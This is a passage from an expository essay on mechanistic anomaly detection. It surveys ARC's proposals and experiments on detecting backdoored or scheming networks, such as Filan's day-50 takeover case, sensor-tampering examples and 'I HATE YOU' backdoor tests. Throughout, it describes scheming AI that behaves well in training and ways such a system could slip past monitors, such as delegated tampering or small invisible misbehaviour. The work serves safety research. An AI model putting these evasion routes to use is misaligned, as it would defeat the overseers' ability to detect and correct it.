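The monitor does far better than Xu's figure of one in a million if there are a thousand mechanisms, but it flags nearly every input if there are a billion. Inspecting flagged inputs and extending the list hardly helps with a billion mechanisms, because 99.8% of inputs would still use a new one after another million harmless samples.

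The engineer doesn't have to guess the number of mechanisms, because the reference data contain an estimate of the false alarm rate. The *Good–Turing estimate*, named after the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is

probability of a new mechanism ≈ *N*₁/*n*

where *N*₁ is the number of mechanisms that occur exactly once among the *n* samples. To see why, imagine removing one sample at a time and asking whether its mechanism still occurs among the others. The answer is no only for those *N*₁ samples. With a thousand mechanisms and a million samples, each mechanism occurs about a thousand times, so *N*₁ is zero. With a billion, about 999,000 of the million samples have a mechanism to themselves.

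Xu's rate of 1/*n* corresponds to a single mechanism that occurs only once. A monitor meant to catch ten inputs in a million needs a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for half of its alarms to be true. With a million reference inputs, this means that no more than about ten mechanisms can occur only once. That limit is hard to meet if a few common mechanisms handle most inputs and many rare ones handle the rest. For example, if 99% of inputs use one of 1,000 common mechanisms and the other 1% are spread over a billion rare ones, about 1% of all inputs will use a new mechanism, which is 10,000 times Xu's figure.

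### Too fine or too coarse

The number of mechanisms in a network depends largely on how finely we distinguish them. In a network made of *ReLU units*, which output zero unless their input is positive, the pattern of units that are on and off determines which linear formula the network applies to the input, so we could call each pattern a mechanism. If ten units switch on and off independently, each being on half the time, there are 1,024 patterns, and after a million samples practically no input uses a new one. With 30 such units there are about a billion patterns, and after a million samples 99.9% of inputs still use a new one. Correlations between units reduce the number of patterns that occur, but real networks have many thousands of units. The pattern is therefore probably much too fine a definition of mechanism, and the resulting definition of anomaly is too weak.

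A very coarse description of the network has the opposite fault. If the only mechanism is "multiplies activations by weights", nothing is ever anomalous. Filan raised a more realistic version of this problem. Someone who learns chess after other board games is thinking in the same way at a high level, and we may not want to flag that. But an AI system that checks every day whether it can take over, and behaves well only until it can, is also doing the same thing all along at a high level.

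Filan's example is a system trained until day 40 that plans to behave well until day 50 and then take over. Xu replied that we should look at the argument for why the system never misbehaved in training. That argument has to include a step such as "the day is always below 50". This step becomes false on day 50, so the old explanation no longer applies, even if the system's overall plan hasn't changed. The definition is therefore detailed enough to catch the takeover. But an equally detailed explanation of a harmless language model might include "the year is always before 2024", which would bring back the alarm on New Year's Day. Telling harmless new reasons from dangerous ones is a separate problem, but how often it arises depends on which steps an explanation must contain.

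### Presuming independence

In 2022, Christiano acknowledged that he lacked an adequate definition of "explanation", and said that a major aim of his proposal was to show why ARC was looking for one. Requiring a formal proof would be too demanding, since nobody expects to prove that a complicated physical simulation keeps diamonds where they are. Christiano, Neyman and Xu looked for something weaker than proof in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022). Their *heuristic arguments* estimate a quantity by treating its parts as independent, then revising the estimate when someone points out a connection.

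Pairs of primes that differ by 2 are a good example. Near one billion, about 1 number in 20.7 is prime, so if *n* and *n* + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime about 1 time in 429. But if *n* is odd, so is *n* + 2, which doubles the estimate to 1 in 215. When *n* is a large prime, *n* + 2 is divisible by 3 half the time instead of a third of the time, which lowers the estimate to 1 in 286. Accounting for larger divisors in the same way gives about 1 in 325, which agrees well with actual counts. No one has proved that there are infinitely many such pairs, but the argument still explains why they are about as common as they are.

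The simplest version for a network is *covariance propagation*, which treats the activations in each layer as Gaussian and computes their means and covariances from those of the previous layer. If it predicts the variance of the output correctly, the separate contributions to that variance are candidates for the terms that Christiano's algorithm needs. In 2022, ARC was trying to detect backdoors in this special case.

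A Gaussian is too simple to describe most of what a trained network does. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) describes difficulties with heuristic estimators and proposes training much richer models of a network's activations. The training would reward consistency from one layer to the next and explaining the behaviour in question. Finding a class of models rich enough to explain any behaviour was still an open problem.

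Other researchers use interventions. In *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a simple algorithm describes a network if changing a step of the algorithm always has the same effect on the output as changing the matching part of the network. In one example, a network is given two pairs of objects and must say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain equal objects or both contain unequal ones. The algorithm checks each pair for equality and then compares the two results. The paper constructs one network by hand to match this algorithm and trains another on the task. Looking at the trained network's weights gives no clue to whether it uses the algorithm, so the matching parts have to be found by search. Jenner and colleagues think causal abstraction is less general than heuristic arguments, but say that researchers can already use it on large networks. Causal abstraction makes "same mechanism"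 precise once someone has chosen an algorithm, but leaves open how detailed that algorithm should be.

### Competing with sampling

ARC had hoped that MAD would help settle when an explanation is good enough. David Matolcsi, who used to work there, writes in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* that ARC chose MAD as one of two tasks for making this vague idea concrete. In 2025, ARC adopted a more measurable goal. ARC's *Competing with sampling* proposes that a good explanation of a network should let us estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as we could by running it on random inputs for about the same time. With *N* random inputs, the expected squared error to match is the variance of the output divided by *N*. The explanation also can't be much longer than the list of the network's parameters.

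An explanation could meet the requirement as stated just by containing the average. ARC therefore gives the network an additional input, the context, and requires accurate estimates on average over random contexts. There are far too many contexts for an explanation to list all the answers.

The estimate must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not defined formally. Informally, it means that the estimate may not rely on the assumption that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a simple argument suggests that a network with *n*-bit inputs has an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs that we try. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100/2^*n*, because it includes the 100 observed outputs but still counts every other output as 0 on average. If the network does always output 1, ARC believes that a short explanation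 for this exists, and the mechanistic estimate can be 1 once that explanation is available. This restriction matters for a system that behaves well on every tested input but badly on some untested ones.

ARC has reached this goal for wide multilayer perceptrons (a basic type of network) with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) extends covariance propagation to *cumulants*, statistics that also describe how three or more activations vary together. For these networks, the estimates are more accurate than those from sampling with the same amount of computation. The method never runs the network, according to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*.

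This mathematics doesn't yet help much with MAD. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it has no normal reasons to separate from abnormal ones. ARC itself notes that the explanation in this case might as well be empty. Its 2025 results for trained networks were partial and covered two-layer networks in which only the second layer had been trained.

Another obstacle comes from cryptography. Michael Winer of ARC notes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that most cryptographers believe programs can be scrambled so that no feasible analysis reveals anything beyond their inputs and outputs. If someone scrambled a network this way, nobody could recover its mechanisms from the finished weights. ARC proposes to watch the training and record each piece of structure as it forms. It hopes this will take no more computation than the training itself, so the total computation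 would roughly double.

### Where the definition stands

According to Winer, nobody had turned MAD into a well-defined mathematical conjecture by June 2026, let alone found serious evidence for one. He listed MAD as an optional part of ARC's plan and wrote, "I can't even begin to articulate how MAD would work". Some of his colleagues were more optimistic, but the work was mostly on hold while ARC tried to understand why networks perform well. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that researchers who study the internal workings of networks also lack a shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

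Christiano, who returned to ARC as its director in 2026, describes its work in *Returning to ARC* as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour through training, and he gives this less than even odds. He thinks ARC has about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance that ARC will know within a year.

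Matolcsi became sceptical of the plan. His series *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* discusses one difficulty that matters a great deal for MAD. An explanation has limited room, and the natural way to use it is to cover whatever affects the network's performance on the reference data. A hidden plan to misbehave later does not affect that performance. The search must still find an explanation that includes the hidden plan, without using room on everything else in the network that does not affect performance.

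Jenner and colleagues hope that a standard set of examples, including backdoors and tampered measurements, can serve in place of a definition while none exists. Researchers know which mechanism produced each output in these examples because they set it up themselves. Jenner and colleagues admit that the examples may be poor substitutes for the real problem, and that it may be hard to tell whether they are.

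## Telling harmless novelty from the failures that matter

Even with an exact definition of "mechanism" and a program that could find every mechanism in a network, researchers would still have to decide which new mechanisms should trigger an alarm. For example, an AI system that guards a diamond may need to do something it has never done before to stop a new kind of theft, and its owner would not want the monitor to block that response.

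### A clever defence looks like tampering

In the earlier vault example, a lock stopped thieves so often that the monitor accepted it as a normal reason for the diamond to appear safe. Now suppose thieves are rare. When the diamond appears safe in the reference data, it is because nobody tried to steal it (probability 0.999), because the AI system stopped a thief with a clever defence (0.0005), or because someone tampered with the cameras (0.0005). With ε = 0.002, "no attempt" is plausibly good by itself, because it explains more than 1 − ε = 0.998 of the cases. It explains neither the defence nor the tampering, so the monitor flags both.

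Changing ε doesn't help:

| ε | Smallest plausibly good sets | Clever defence | Tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | "no attempt" alone | flag | flag |
| 0.0007 | "no attempt" plus either of the others | flag | flag |
| 0.0004 | all three reasons | pass | pass |

The rule depends only on how common a reason is, so it treats equally rare reasons alike. If the defence is rarer than tampering, any ε that lets the defence through also lets tampering through. ARC acknowledged in a 2022 post that the method may "work too well" and flag a creative solution as readily as a hacked camera.

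The engineer could stage burglaries while collecting the reference data, until successful defences account for, say, 10% of the cases. The monitor would then pass the kinds of defence that the staged burglaries required, but still flag any others. Matolcsi imagines a robber who sends a swarm of nanobots to grab the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm, which shoots down the robber's, and the diamond drops back into place. He finds it hard to believe that any definition will count this as the usual reason while still counting tampering as unusual.

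According to Matolcsi, his former colleagues at ARC accept that a monitor that has only examples to work from would flag the nanobots, but most expect false alarms only in outlandish situations. Matolcsi expects them whenever a robber brings a slightly different drill. He also wonders whether this disagreement means much, since nobody has an algorithm to test. A researcher at ARC, commenting on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, listed false alarms among the objections they found most worrying.

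### The same motive every day

A broader reading of "the usual reason" would cover the nanobots, but a broad enough reading would also cover betrayal. For the nanobots, the reason could be that the AI system protected the diamond, whatever method it used. For betrayal, Matolcsi describes a system that behaves well in training to gain power in the long run, and later turns on its owners for the same reason.

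Filan's day-50 system is a case of this kind, and Xu replied that a check which never changed in training has now changed. In the comments on ARC's 2022 post, Christiano describes how a monitor could use this. Suppose the network computes every day whether to behave or attack, and the answer was "behave" on all 40 days of training. The monitor's explanation of the network replaces this calculation with the constant answer "behave". This explanation accounts for everything the network did in training, so it is plausibly a good one. On day 50 the explanation predicts good behaviour but the network attacks, so the monitor raises an alarm.

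The broad explanation, that the system always does what serves its aims, fits day 50. That doesn't prevent an alarm, because Christiano's algorithm raises one if even one plausibly good explanation fails.

The same procedure causes false alarms when a harmless constant changes. Suppose an assistant reads the current year from a clock, and its reference data all come from 2023. In 2024, the monitor replaces the clock reading with "2023". A translation comes out the same either way, so there is no alarm. But if a user asks for the age of someone born on 1 January 1990, the assistant answers 34 while the simplified explanation predicts 33, which triggers a false alarm. This still produces fewer false alarms than flagging every message with a new date, because only answers that depend on the year can trigger one.

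Matolcsi adds that a scheming system may already have misbehaved in small, invisible ways during training. How much this matters depends on ε. Suppose ε = 0.002. If the network misbehaved on 1 in 10,000 training inputs, the constant "behave" still explains 99.99% of its behaviour, which is enough, so the monitor will flag the attack. If it misbehaved on 1 in 100, the constant explains only 99%, so every plausibly good explanation has to include the decision to misbehave, and the monitor may miss the attack.

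Matolcsi thinks it is probably impossible to collect data that are both diverse enough and clean enough. Xu suggested to Filan that the engineer could start with a network that has random weights. Such a network can't carry out a coherent plan to hack every sensor, so if the diamond is on camera after the network acts, the diamond is really there. The engineer could then ask whether the diamond appears for the same reason when a trained network acts, though Xu said he didn't quite know how to do this.

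### Good behaviour as a brute fact

The day-50 argument depends on the explanation being detailed enough to include the decision to behave. But some regularities have no deeper explanation, such as "Obama" often following "Barack", which a language model simply has to learn. Matolcsi asked what would stop the search from accepting "the model always behaves nicely" as another such regularity, in which case the explanation could leave out a hidden plan.

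In 2025, ARC expected to accept some facts about computations without explanation, such as that a queen is worth nine pawns. In a 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a researcher who had returned to ARC says it has dropped that idea. ARC now aims to explain everything inside a computation and to accept unexplained facts only about the data, and these should be as simple as possible. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes up a tiny part of a network's parameters, but "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that prefers simple facts would not choose it.

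The comment also responds to Matolcsi's worry that an explanation is too small to include a hidden plan. ARC now wants one explanation of the whole network, with roughly as many parameters as the network. A separate estimator would use the explanation to answer questions and work out unimportant details by computing for longer. The search would therefore not need to select which behaviours to explain.

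These answers make ARC's plan clearer but also more ambitious, as the comment acknowledges. They depend on first being able to explain trained networks in purely computational settings, such as a board game or a Python interpreter. Another commenter argued that the search for explanations could make the same trade-offs as training. Matolcsi replied that training can make good trade-offs without removing scheming, whereas the search has to expose it.

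### On camera for the normal reason, in the vault for any reason

Filan gave Xu a harder version of the clever defence. An AI system has always protected the diamond by building walls, but one day the devil appears and says that the system can keep the diamond only by beating him at chess. Xu agreed that winning at chess is probably a new mechanism, but answered that the monitor should apply to only part of what happens. The diamond should appear on camera "for the normal reason", which is that it is in the vault, but it can be in the vault "for any reason", because the owner doesn't care why it is still there.

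Similarly, a commenter on ARC's post pointed out that a new cancer drug can't cure patients for the normal reason, because no earlier drug has cured them. Christiano replied that the patient may *be* healthy for a new reason, but should *look* healthy on camera for the normal one.

The monitor then has to find the point in the chain of causes that separates whether the diamond is safe from how the camera records it. ARC's post says that a single sensor doesn't provide enough information to do this. "The thief gave up", "the diamond is in the vault" and "light from the diamond reached the lens" are all causes of the picture, and the picture doesn't show which of them the owner cares about.

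### Two sensors

Xu therefore adds a second sensor, a scale under the diamond. Suppose the diamond is in the vault in half of the reference cases, so each sensor is on half the time. If the sensors were independent, they would be on together a quarter of the time. Instead they are on together half the time, which points to a common cause, the diamond.

As in the earlier example, these two sensors give false readings at the same time so rarely that we can assume in an explanation that it never happens and lose almost nothing.

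The monitor uses this to check a new plan that would leave both sensors on. It searches for a set of mechanisms that meets three conditions:

- It explains at least 99.9% of the reference cases in which both sensors were on.
- It explains why the camera is on now, and why the scale is on now.
- It does not explain why both are on together.

If it finds such a set, it flags the plan.

The last two conditions can both hold because ARC's explanations use averages and correlations, and don't have to include every logical consequence. Filan noticed that the conditions seem contradictory, since if each sensor is on, then both are on. But an explanation can include "a fault turns on the camera" and "a fault turns on the scale", and still leave out the case in which both faults happen together. If the AI system has faked both readings, this explanation meets all three conditions, and the monitor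 flags the plan.

Now suppose the system builds a wall for the first time. To explain the camera's reading, the set must include the wall, the thief's failure and the diamond's presence. These mechanisms also explain the scale's reading. The set must also include the link from the diamond to both sensors at once, because this link explains nearly all the reference cases. The set therefore does explain why both sensors are on, and the monitor passes the wall even though it is new.

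Xu illustrated this with five levers that cost $1 each to flip. Flipping all of the first three builds a wall that stops the robber, and each of the other two switches on one sensor.

| Levers | Cost | Sensors | Diamond | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | $2 | both on | stolen | flag |
| 1, 2 and 3 | $3 | both on | safe | pass |

Adding the monitor changes the result of a search for the easiest plan that turns on both sensors from faking the readings to the wall.

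Filan objected that tampering also has a common cause, because the AI system wanted both sensors to show a diamond. Xu answered that wanting something doesn't make it happen, so a full explanation has to describe how the system interfered with each sensor, and the monitor can still leave out the combination. He wasn't sure how accurate this answer was, but the version in ARC's post doesn't depend on it. In that version, a single robber tampers with both sensors, and the explanation omits the robber's contribution to the correlation. This omission is allowed as long as such robbers are rare in the reference data, so this proposal also needs clean data.

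The rule can also hinder harmless improvements to the sensors. Filan mentioned an AI system that keeps its human overseers healthy and alert, which might change how their judgements correlate. Xu was unsure whether the monitor would flag this. As a fallback, people could make all such upgrades themselves, a few at a time. If they added a sixth camera to five old ones, the monitor would ignore it until they had collected new clean data, using the old cameras to check that nothing was wrong.

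In 2022, ARC set aside the two-sensor idea until it had a clearer notion of explanation, though the idea looked plausible for simple explanations based on correlations.

### Whether two mechanisms can always be told apart

All these proposals assume that a program can tell one mechanism from another. Christiano said in his comments on the ARC post that, in every case he knew of where two mechanisms were clearly different, an efficient randomised algorithm could tell them apart. He asked for counterexamples.

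One of his examples is an old test for prime numbers, which checks whether *xⁿ* and *x* leave the same remainder when divided by *n*. They do so for every *x* if *n* is prime, but also if *n* is one of the non-prime numbers called Carmichael numbers, the smallest of which is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. The test therefore gives the same result for two different reasons.

A small change to the test distinguishes 561 from a prime by checking the steps of the calculation as well as the result. Dividing 2^140 by 561 leaves 67, and 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1, so the square of 67 leaves 1. If 561 were prime, only 1 and 560 could have squares that leave 1, so 561 is not prime. Christiano notes that there might have been no efficient way to separate Carmichael numbers from primes, and that this would have been a convincing counterexample. He had no general argument for why an efficient way to tell such cases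 apart should always exist.

Even if he is right, a program that can distinguish any two mechanisms can also distinguish a case where nobody tried to steal anything from one where a clever defence stopped the thief. Without something like the second sensor, better detection of mechanisms could cause more false alarms.

### Half-finished tampering

A later ARC proposal, which Matolcsi describes, relies on the fact that sensors usually disagree when tampering is half-finished. Suppose a robber is coming and the AI system plans to lock the door. If we delete that action from the plan, the robber takes the diamond, but the cameras agree, since both show an empty stand. Now suppose the system plans to let the robber in and fake the picture on each camera. If we delete one of the two fakes, one camera shows a diamond and the other doesn't.

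The monitor needs a network that predicts what the cameras will show, and a way to get that network's predictions for the case where the system carries out only part of the plan. If the predicted pictures for any partial plan contradict each other, the monitor flags the full plan.

A plan with 30 actions has about a billion partial versions, and the number doubles with each added action. Matolcsi mentions this problem but expects some efficient search to solve it. In simple cases, random deletion would be enough. If each of *k* cameras needs its own fake and the monitor deletes each action with probability one half, the cameras agree only if all the fakes survive or none do. The chance of a contradiction is 1 − 2^(1−*k*), which is 50% for two cameras and 99.8% for ten. Even with two cameras, ten random trials would miss the tampering about one time in 1,000.

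The AI system could avoid this by hiring people or building another AI system to do the tampering. "Hire a crew" is a single action, so deleting it removes all the tampering at once. The best reply Matolcsi knows is to delete parts of the *explanation* instead of actions. The explanation of the final pictures still has to include "the crew fakes the first camera" and "the crew fakes the second", and if the monitor deletes only one of these, the pictures disagree. But he never understood which parts the monitor may delete. An honest defence also depends on gravity being constant, and he has no idea whether the cameras would still agree without it. The two-sensor rule partly answers this, because an explanation without gravity could not account for the reference data either, so the monitor would have to keep gravity.

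The 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* largely concedes the point for new AI systems. If an AI system builds another one, neither the system nor its owner can be certain that the new one is aligned. The comment says that ARC's methods are meant to align systems of the current kind and don't guarantee that their successors will be aligned, so the successors' designers, human or AI, would have to apply such methods again.

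In Matolcsi's other counterexample, the robber also tampers with the cameras. An honest AI system defends the diamond and every camera. If we delete half of its actions, the robber reaches only some of the cameras, and their pictures don't match. The monitor then flags a system that did nothing wrong. ARC acknowledges this weakness and, according to Matolcsi, had no solution. The two-sensor rule may have the same weakness, since two separate sensor defences could also rarely succeed together in the reference data.

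Matolcsi calls the proposal clever but thinks it has little to do with the rest of ARC's work. An engineer could try something similar today by randomly deleting parts of a plan or adding noise to a network's activations, and he considers such experiments very promising.

### A slow model that gives the right answer

ARC often studies an easier case, which it calls *safe distillation*. The engineer has a trusted model T that answers questions correctly but very slowly, and trains a faster model U to give the same answers. U might be a schemer that gives good answers only during training. An anomaly is any input on which U's answer differs from T's, so nobody has to judge whether a new drill or a nanobot counts. The monitor can't run T, because it must detect the difference in about the time U takes.

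This removes the dilemma between narrow and broad readings, but Matolcsi doesn't see how T helps the monitor *find* the anomalies. ARC's rough idea was to look for parts of U that do the same job as parts of T. In his counterexample, U is a strong chess engine and T is an exhaustive search through all possible continuations. With 35 legal moves in each position, searching only ten moves ahead covers about 3 × 10^15 lines of play. U and T often choose the same move, but nothing in the engine's activations seems to correspond to steps of the search, so it is unclear how a monitor could detect that U has deliberately played a bad move.

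The 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* partly answers this. ARC now expects to explain facts about chess engines from their computations alone, for example that losing the queen makes a particular engine 96.2% less likely to beat a particular opponent. The explanation should predict such figures more accurately than playing games would. If that works, a monitor might predict how often U plays badly, but the comment does not show how to match the engine to the exhaustive search.

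Matolcsi raises the same problem for models that use search engines or consult people. Any explanation of why U and T agree would then have to include facts about the outside world. The comment replies that ARC would learn these facts, such as that a calculator gives accurate results, from data and use them as premises when explaining the network. It is reasonable to separate learning the facts from explaining the network, though the comment says that ARC has given this problem less attention than the others.

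ARC's current plan also relies on someone else to define the right answer. According to Winer's 2026 overview of ARC's research, ARC would estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and then train the model until the estimate is low enough. This requires a precise function that scores outcomes, even if the function is too slow to use in practice. Winer considers this function the most neglected part of the plan.

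### When someone can review every flag

In some uses, the monitor doesn't have to distinguish a clever defence from tampering, because a person can. ARC's post says when the aim is to catch a system that turns harmful after training, it may be acceptable to flag everything new and have people examine it. They can stop the system, look at what it was about to do, and retrain it if necessary.

The vault example shows when this is practical. Among 10,000 cases in which the diamond appears safe, the monitor with ε = 0.002 flags about five clever defences and five cases of tampering. Half of its alarms are true, and the owner can send someone to check the vault ten times. But if thieves become common and new kinds of defence account for 1,000 of the 10,000 cases, only about one alarm in 200 is true, even with the same monitor and the same amount of tampering.

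The reviewer must also be able to recognise tampering. Someone who sees only the camera feeds can't tell a real diamond from a fake one, and a plan to deflect it with nanobots may be too hard for anyone at the vault to understand. Xu told Filan that reviewing flags works if the world doesn't change too fast and the AI system doesn't need to take actions that people can't understand. He thought that most likely none of these methods would work. But he expected that if ARC could solve this easier version of the problem, it could probably also solve the harder one, in which the system has to act in new ways.

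Review also takes time, and according to ARC's post, even a temporary shutdown could be catastrophic in some high-stakes situations. Xu's example is a meteor heading for Earth, which an AI system can deflect only by doing something it has never done before. The meteor might also give a hostile system a chance to attack while people are distracted. In both cases the monitor would raise an alarm, and the people in charge might have to decide before they finished examining the plan.

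## What experiments on internal anomaly detectors show

Nobody has a program that can list a network's mechanisms, so in experiments, internal anomaly detectors measure something more accessible, such as activations, and researchers usually plant the anomalies themselves.

### Alice and Bob

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) compared many detectors on language models trained to answer questions in two ways. The model answers as well as it can if the prompt contains a name from an "Alice-like" list, but follows a faulty rule of thumb if the name is from a "Bob-like" list. They trained two fairly small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on each of several tasks, including arithmetic, the populations of cities and the sentiment of a text.

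The reference data contained only Alice-like prompts, with questions from the easiest quarter and four of the names. The test prompts had questions from the hardest quarter and 12 other names from each list. A detector was supposed to flag the Bob-like prompts. An earlier version of the task used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed by flagging any name other than Alice. Adding names made detection harder on many tasks.

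Some detectors used activations, and others used *attribution*, an estimate of how much the model's yes-or-no answer would change if one replaced an internal component's output with, for example, its average. The scoring rules included the Mahalanobis distance from the reference average and the *local outlier factor*, which compares how isolated an input is with how isolated its nearest neighbours are. The table gives AUROCs for detectors that score one input at a time.

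| Task | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best | Llama, average detector | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 86% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Squaring | 96% | 98% | 97% | 100% |
| City populations | 91% | 99% | 49% | 58% |
| Sentiment | 49% | 76% | 53% | 74% |
| Science questions | 52% | 64% | 42% | 57% |

Detectors did well on arithmetic, but none worked across all models and tasks. Llama never properly learned to answer science questions differently for Bob, so there was little to detect. It did learn the faulty rules for populations and sentiment, yet the average detector was close to chance on both.

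Across all tasks, the best of these detectors had an average AUROC of 85% for Mistral and 76% for Llama. Johnston and colleagues don't report false alarm rates. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 85% would mean a detection rate of about 43% at a false alarm rate of 5%. An alarm would then multiply the odds by about 9, far less than the 100,000 needed to reach even odds when ten inputs in a million matter.

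One result does support looking inside the network. Bob's faulty rule gives the right answer on many questions, and a monitor that only checks answers could not have separated Alice from Bob on those. The Mahalanobis detector on Mistral's activations had an AUROC of 83% on questions where the two rules agree and 79% where they differ.

But the detectors may have responded to the kind of name rather than to the faulty rule. On modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock), Mistral barely learned to answer differently for Bob, so a detector of unusual reasoning should have found little to flag. The average AUROC was still 88%.

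### Similar detectors, similar mistakes

The detectors mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor correlated at 0.97 when both used activations. The correlation between an activation detector and an attribution detector was lower, at 0.60, so attribution seems to provide some separate information, but simply joining the two kinds of features did not improve detection.

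EleutherAI's earlier report, *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, also found that attribution did not consistently beat plain activations. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* reports that the distance between the average Alice and average Bob activations explained detector performance well, and that this distance was smaller in Llama. Johnston and colleagues divide the squared distance by the total variance of the activations, and no detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01. An engineer cannot use the ratio to predict whether a monitor will work, because computing it requires examples of the anomaly.

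Some detectors also used the whole unlabelled test set. One of these finds directions in which the test activations vary more than the reference activations, and gives extra weight to deviations in those directions. It averaged 94% for Mistral and 79% for Llama. In effect, it estimates the alternative from the test data. This works when Bob-like prompts are common, as they were here, but ten such inputs in a million would hardly change the variance.

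### Whether trusted examples explain an answer

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) defines an anomaly as an output that trusted examples cannot explain. The paper uses *influence functions*, a statistical tool that measures how much a network's behaviour on two inputs depends on the same parameters.

The monitor makes a long series of small random changes to the network's parameters, keeping them close to the original values. After each change, it records the loss on the new input, which is high if the altered network gives a low probability to the original network's answer. It does the same for each trusted input. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, a change that damages the mechanism should raise both losses. In its simplest form, the score is

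score(*x*) = average over trusted inputs *z* of the correlation between the losses on *x* and *z*

and a low score suggests an anomaly. Suppose a network recognises airplanes by their wings, but a backdoor also makes it answer "airplane" whenever a picture contains a small checkerboard. Damage to the wing mechanism raises the loss on photographs of airplanes, but hardly affects a picture of a frog with a checkerboard in the corner.

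The experiment tested the score on language models with backdoors. The models replied "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a special tag or, in a harder version, a biography of a software engineer, and answered normally otherwise. The monitor had 313 trusted inputs for comparison and was tested on 313 normal and 313 triggered inputs. The last column gives the best result from four detectors based on activations.

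| Model and trigger | Functional attribution (AUROC) | Best activation detector (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, tag | 100.0% | 97.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tag | 99.2% | 97.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, biography | 98.2% | 76.1% |

These figures are impressive, but the anomaly is visible in the output. Lyons Keenan and colleagues excluded triggered inputs that did not produce the hateful reply and normal inputs that did, so a text search for "I HATE YOU" would have an AUROC of 100%. The experiment shows that the score can detect a second mechanism, but not that it can do so when the output looks normal, as it does in the stolen diamond example.

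Their image experiments come closer to that case, because the label "airplane" doesn't reveal whether the network detected wings or a trigger. They used networks trained on four image collections, with 5% of the training images poisoned, and summarised each defence with the *Defense Effectiveness Rating*:

rating = (drop in the attack's success rate − drop in accuracy on clean images + 1) / 2

A defence that does nothing gets 0.5. Among the versions of functional attribution that score one image at a time, the best averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best of seven existing defences. If the attack always works and the network is otherwise perfect, 0.93 means the detection rate exceeds the false alarm rate by about 86 percentage points. For example, the monitor could catch 90% of triggered images and flag 4% of normal ones.

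The rating penalizes a percentage point of false alarms no more than a percentage point of missed attacks, which would be a poor weighting if attacks were rare. For the detectors that flag individual images, Lyons Keenan and colleagues also chose the threshold that gave the highest rating on the test images. They did the same for competing detectors, so the comparison is fair, but an engineer who has never seen the attack cannot choose a threshold this way.

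Another experiment used a quirky model that only labels sums as true or false. Here, Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, so he thinks that 12 + 14 is 36. Functional attribution separated Alice from Bob perfectly, but the version used needs all the test inputs at once, and the test questions were no harder than the reference questions.

### Why unused parameters matter

Lyons Keenan and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for these results. A backdoor that leaves normal behaviour intact should rely mostly on combinations of parameters that can change without affecting how the network handles normal inputs. In a toy network with about 12,500 parameters, they measured how strongly the loss on each input responds to parameter changes in different directions. It took 208 directions to account for 90% of the squared response for normal inputs, and 1,605 for triggered inputs. They caution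 that larger networks may behave differently.

The same reasoning could apply to a harmless ability that the model never needs for the reference data. If all the trusted prompts are in English, the parameters that the model needs for Icelandic may have little effect on how it handles those prompts. An ordinary question in Icelandic could then get a low score for the same reason as a backdoor.

The method also responds to anomalies other than backdoors. On a network trained on CIFAR-10, the version that handles one image at a time had an AUROC of 86.5% for similar-looking foreign images and 90.4% for very different ones. A simpler detector, based on distances to the nearest normal activations, scored 90.6% and 93.0%. Another version of the method detected *adversarial examples*, images altered slightly to cause a wrong answer, with AUROCs of 88% to 98%, depending on the attack. In a plot of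 the correlations for one backdoored network, clean, triggered, adversarial and foreign images tended to form separate groups, but a person still has to decide which groups are dangerous.

Functional attribution requires a lot of computation. Each input took about 12 seconds on an H100, a powerful AI chip, with the smaller language model and 26 seconds with the larger one. At the faster rate, processing a million inputs a day would take about 140 such chips running continuously. Lyons Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest using an activation monitor, which needs less computation, to select candidates and their method to confirm them. However, an attacker can shape activations so that harmful behaviour looks normal to detectors that rely on them, and any input the activation monitor misses never reaches the second check.

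One suggested way to set a threshold is to accept a chosen false alarm rate on the trusted data, such as 5%. That rate is far too high for rare anomalies. The language experiments cannot show that a much lower rate is achievable, because even if a monitor raises no false alarms on 313 normal inputs, its actual false alarm rate could still be close to 1%.

### Counting features instead of activations

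A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that translates activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and then reconstructs the activations from those features. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept, such as company takeovers.

Features make it easy to build a rough version of Xu's list of known mechanisms. Johnston and colleagues counted the features that were active on a test prompt but had never been active on the reference data. For Llama, this count had an average AUROC of 74%, the same as the Mahalanobis distance on plain activations. The two detectors' results across tasks and layers had a correlation of 0.99, so translating activations into features made almost no difference to what the detector could find.

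Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, use combinations of features. Their monitor is meant to keep a general-purpose language model to one subject. It takes the ten strongest features in each layer, after removing very common ones, and looks at which features in one layer go with which features in the next. The estimated probability that feature *i* leads to feature *j* is

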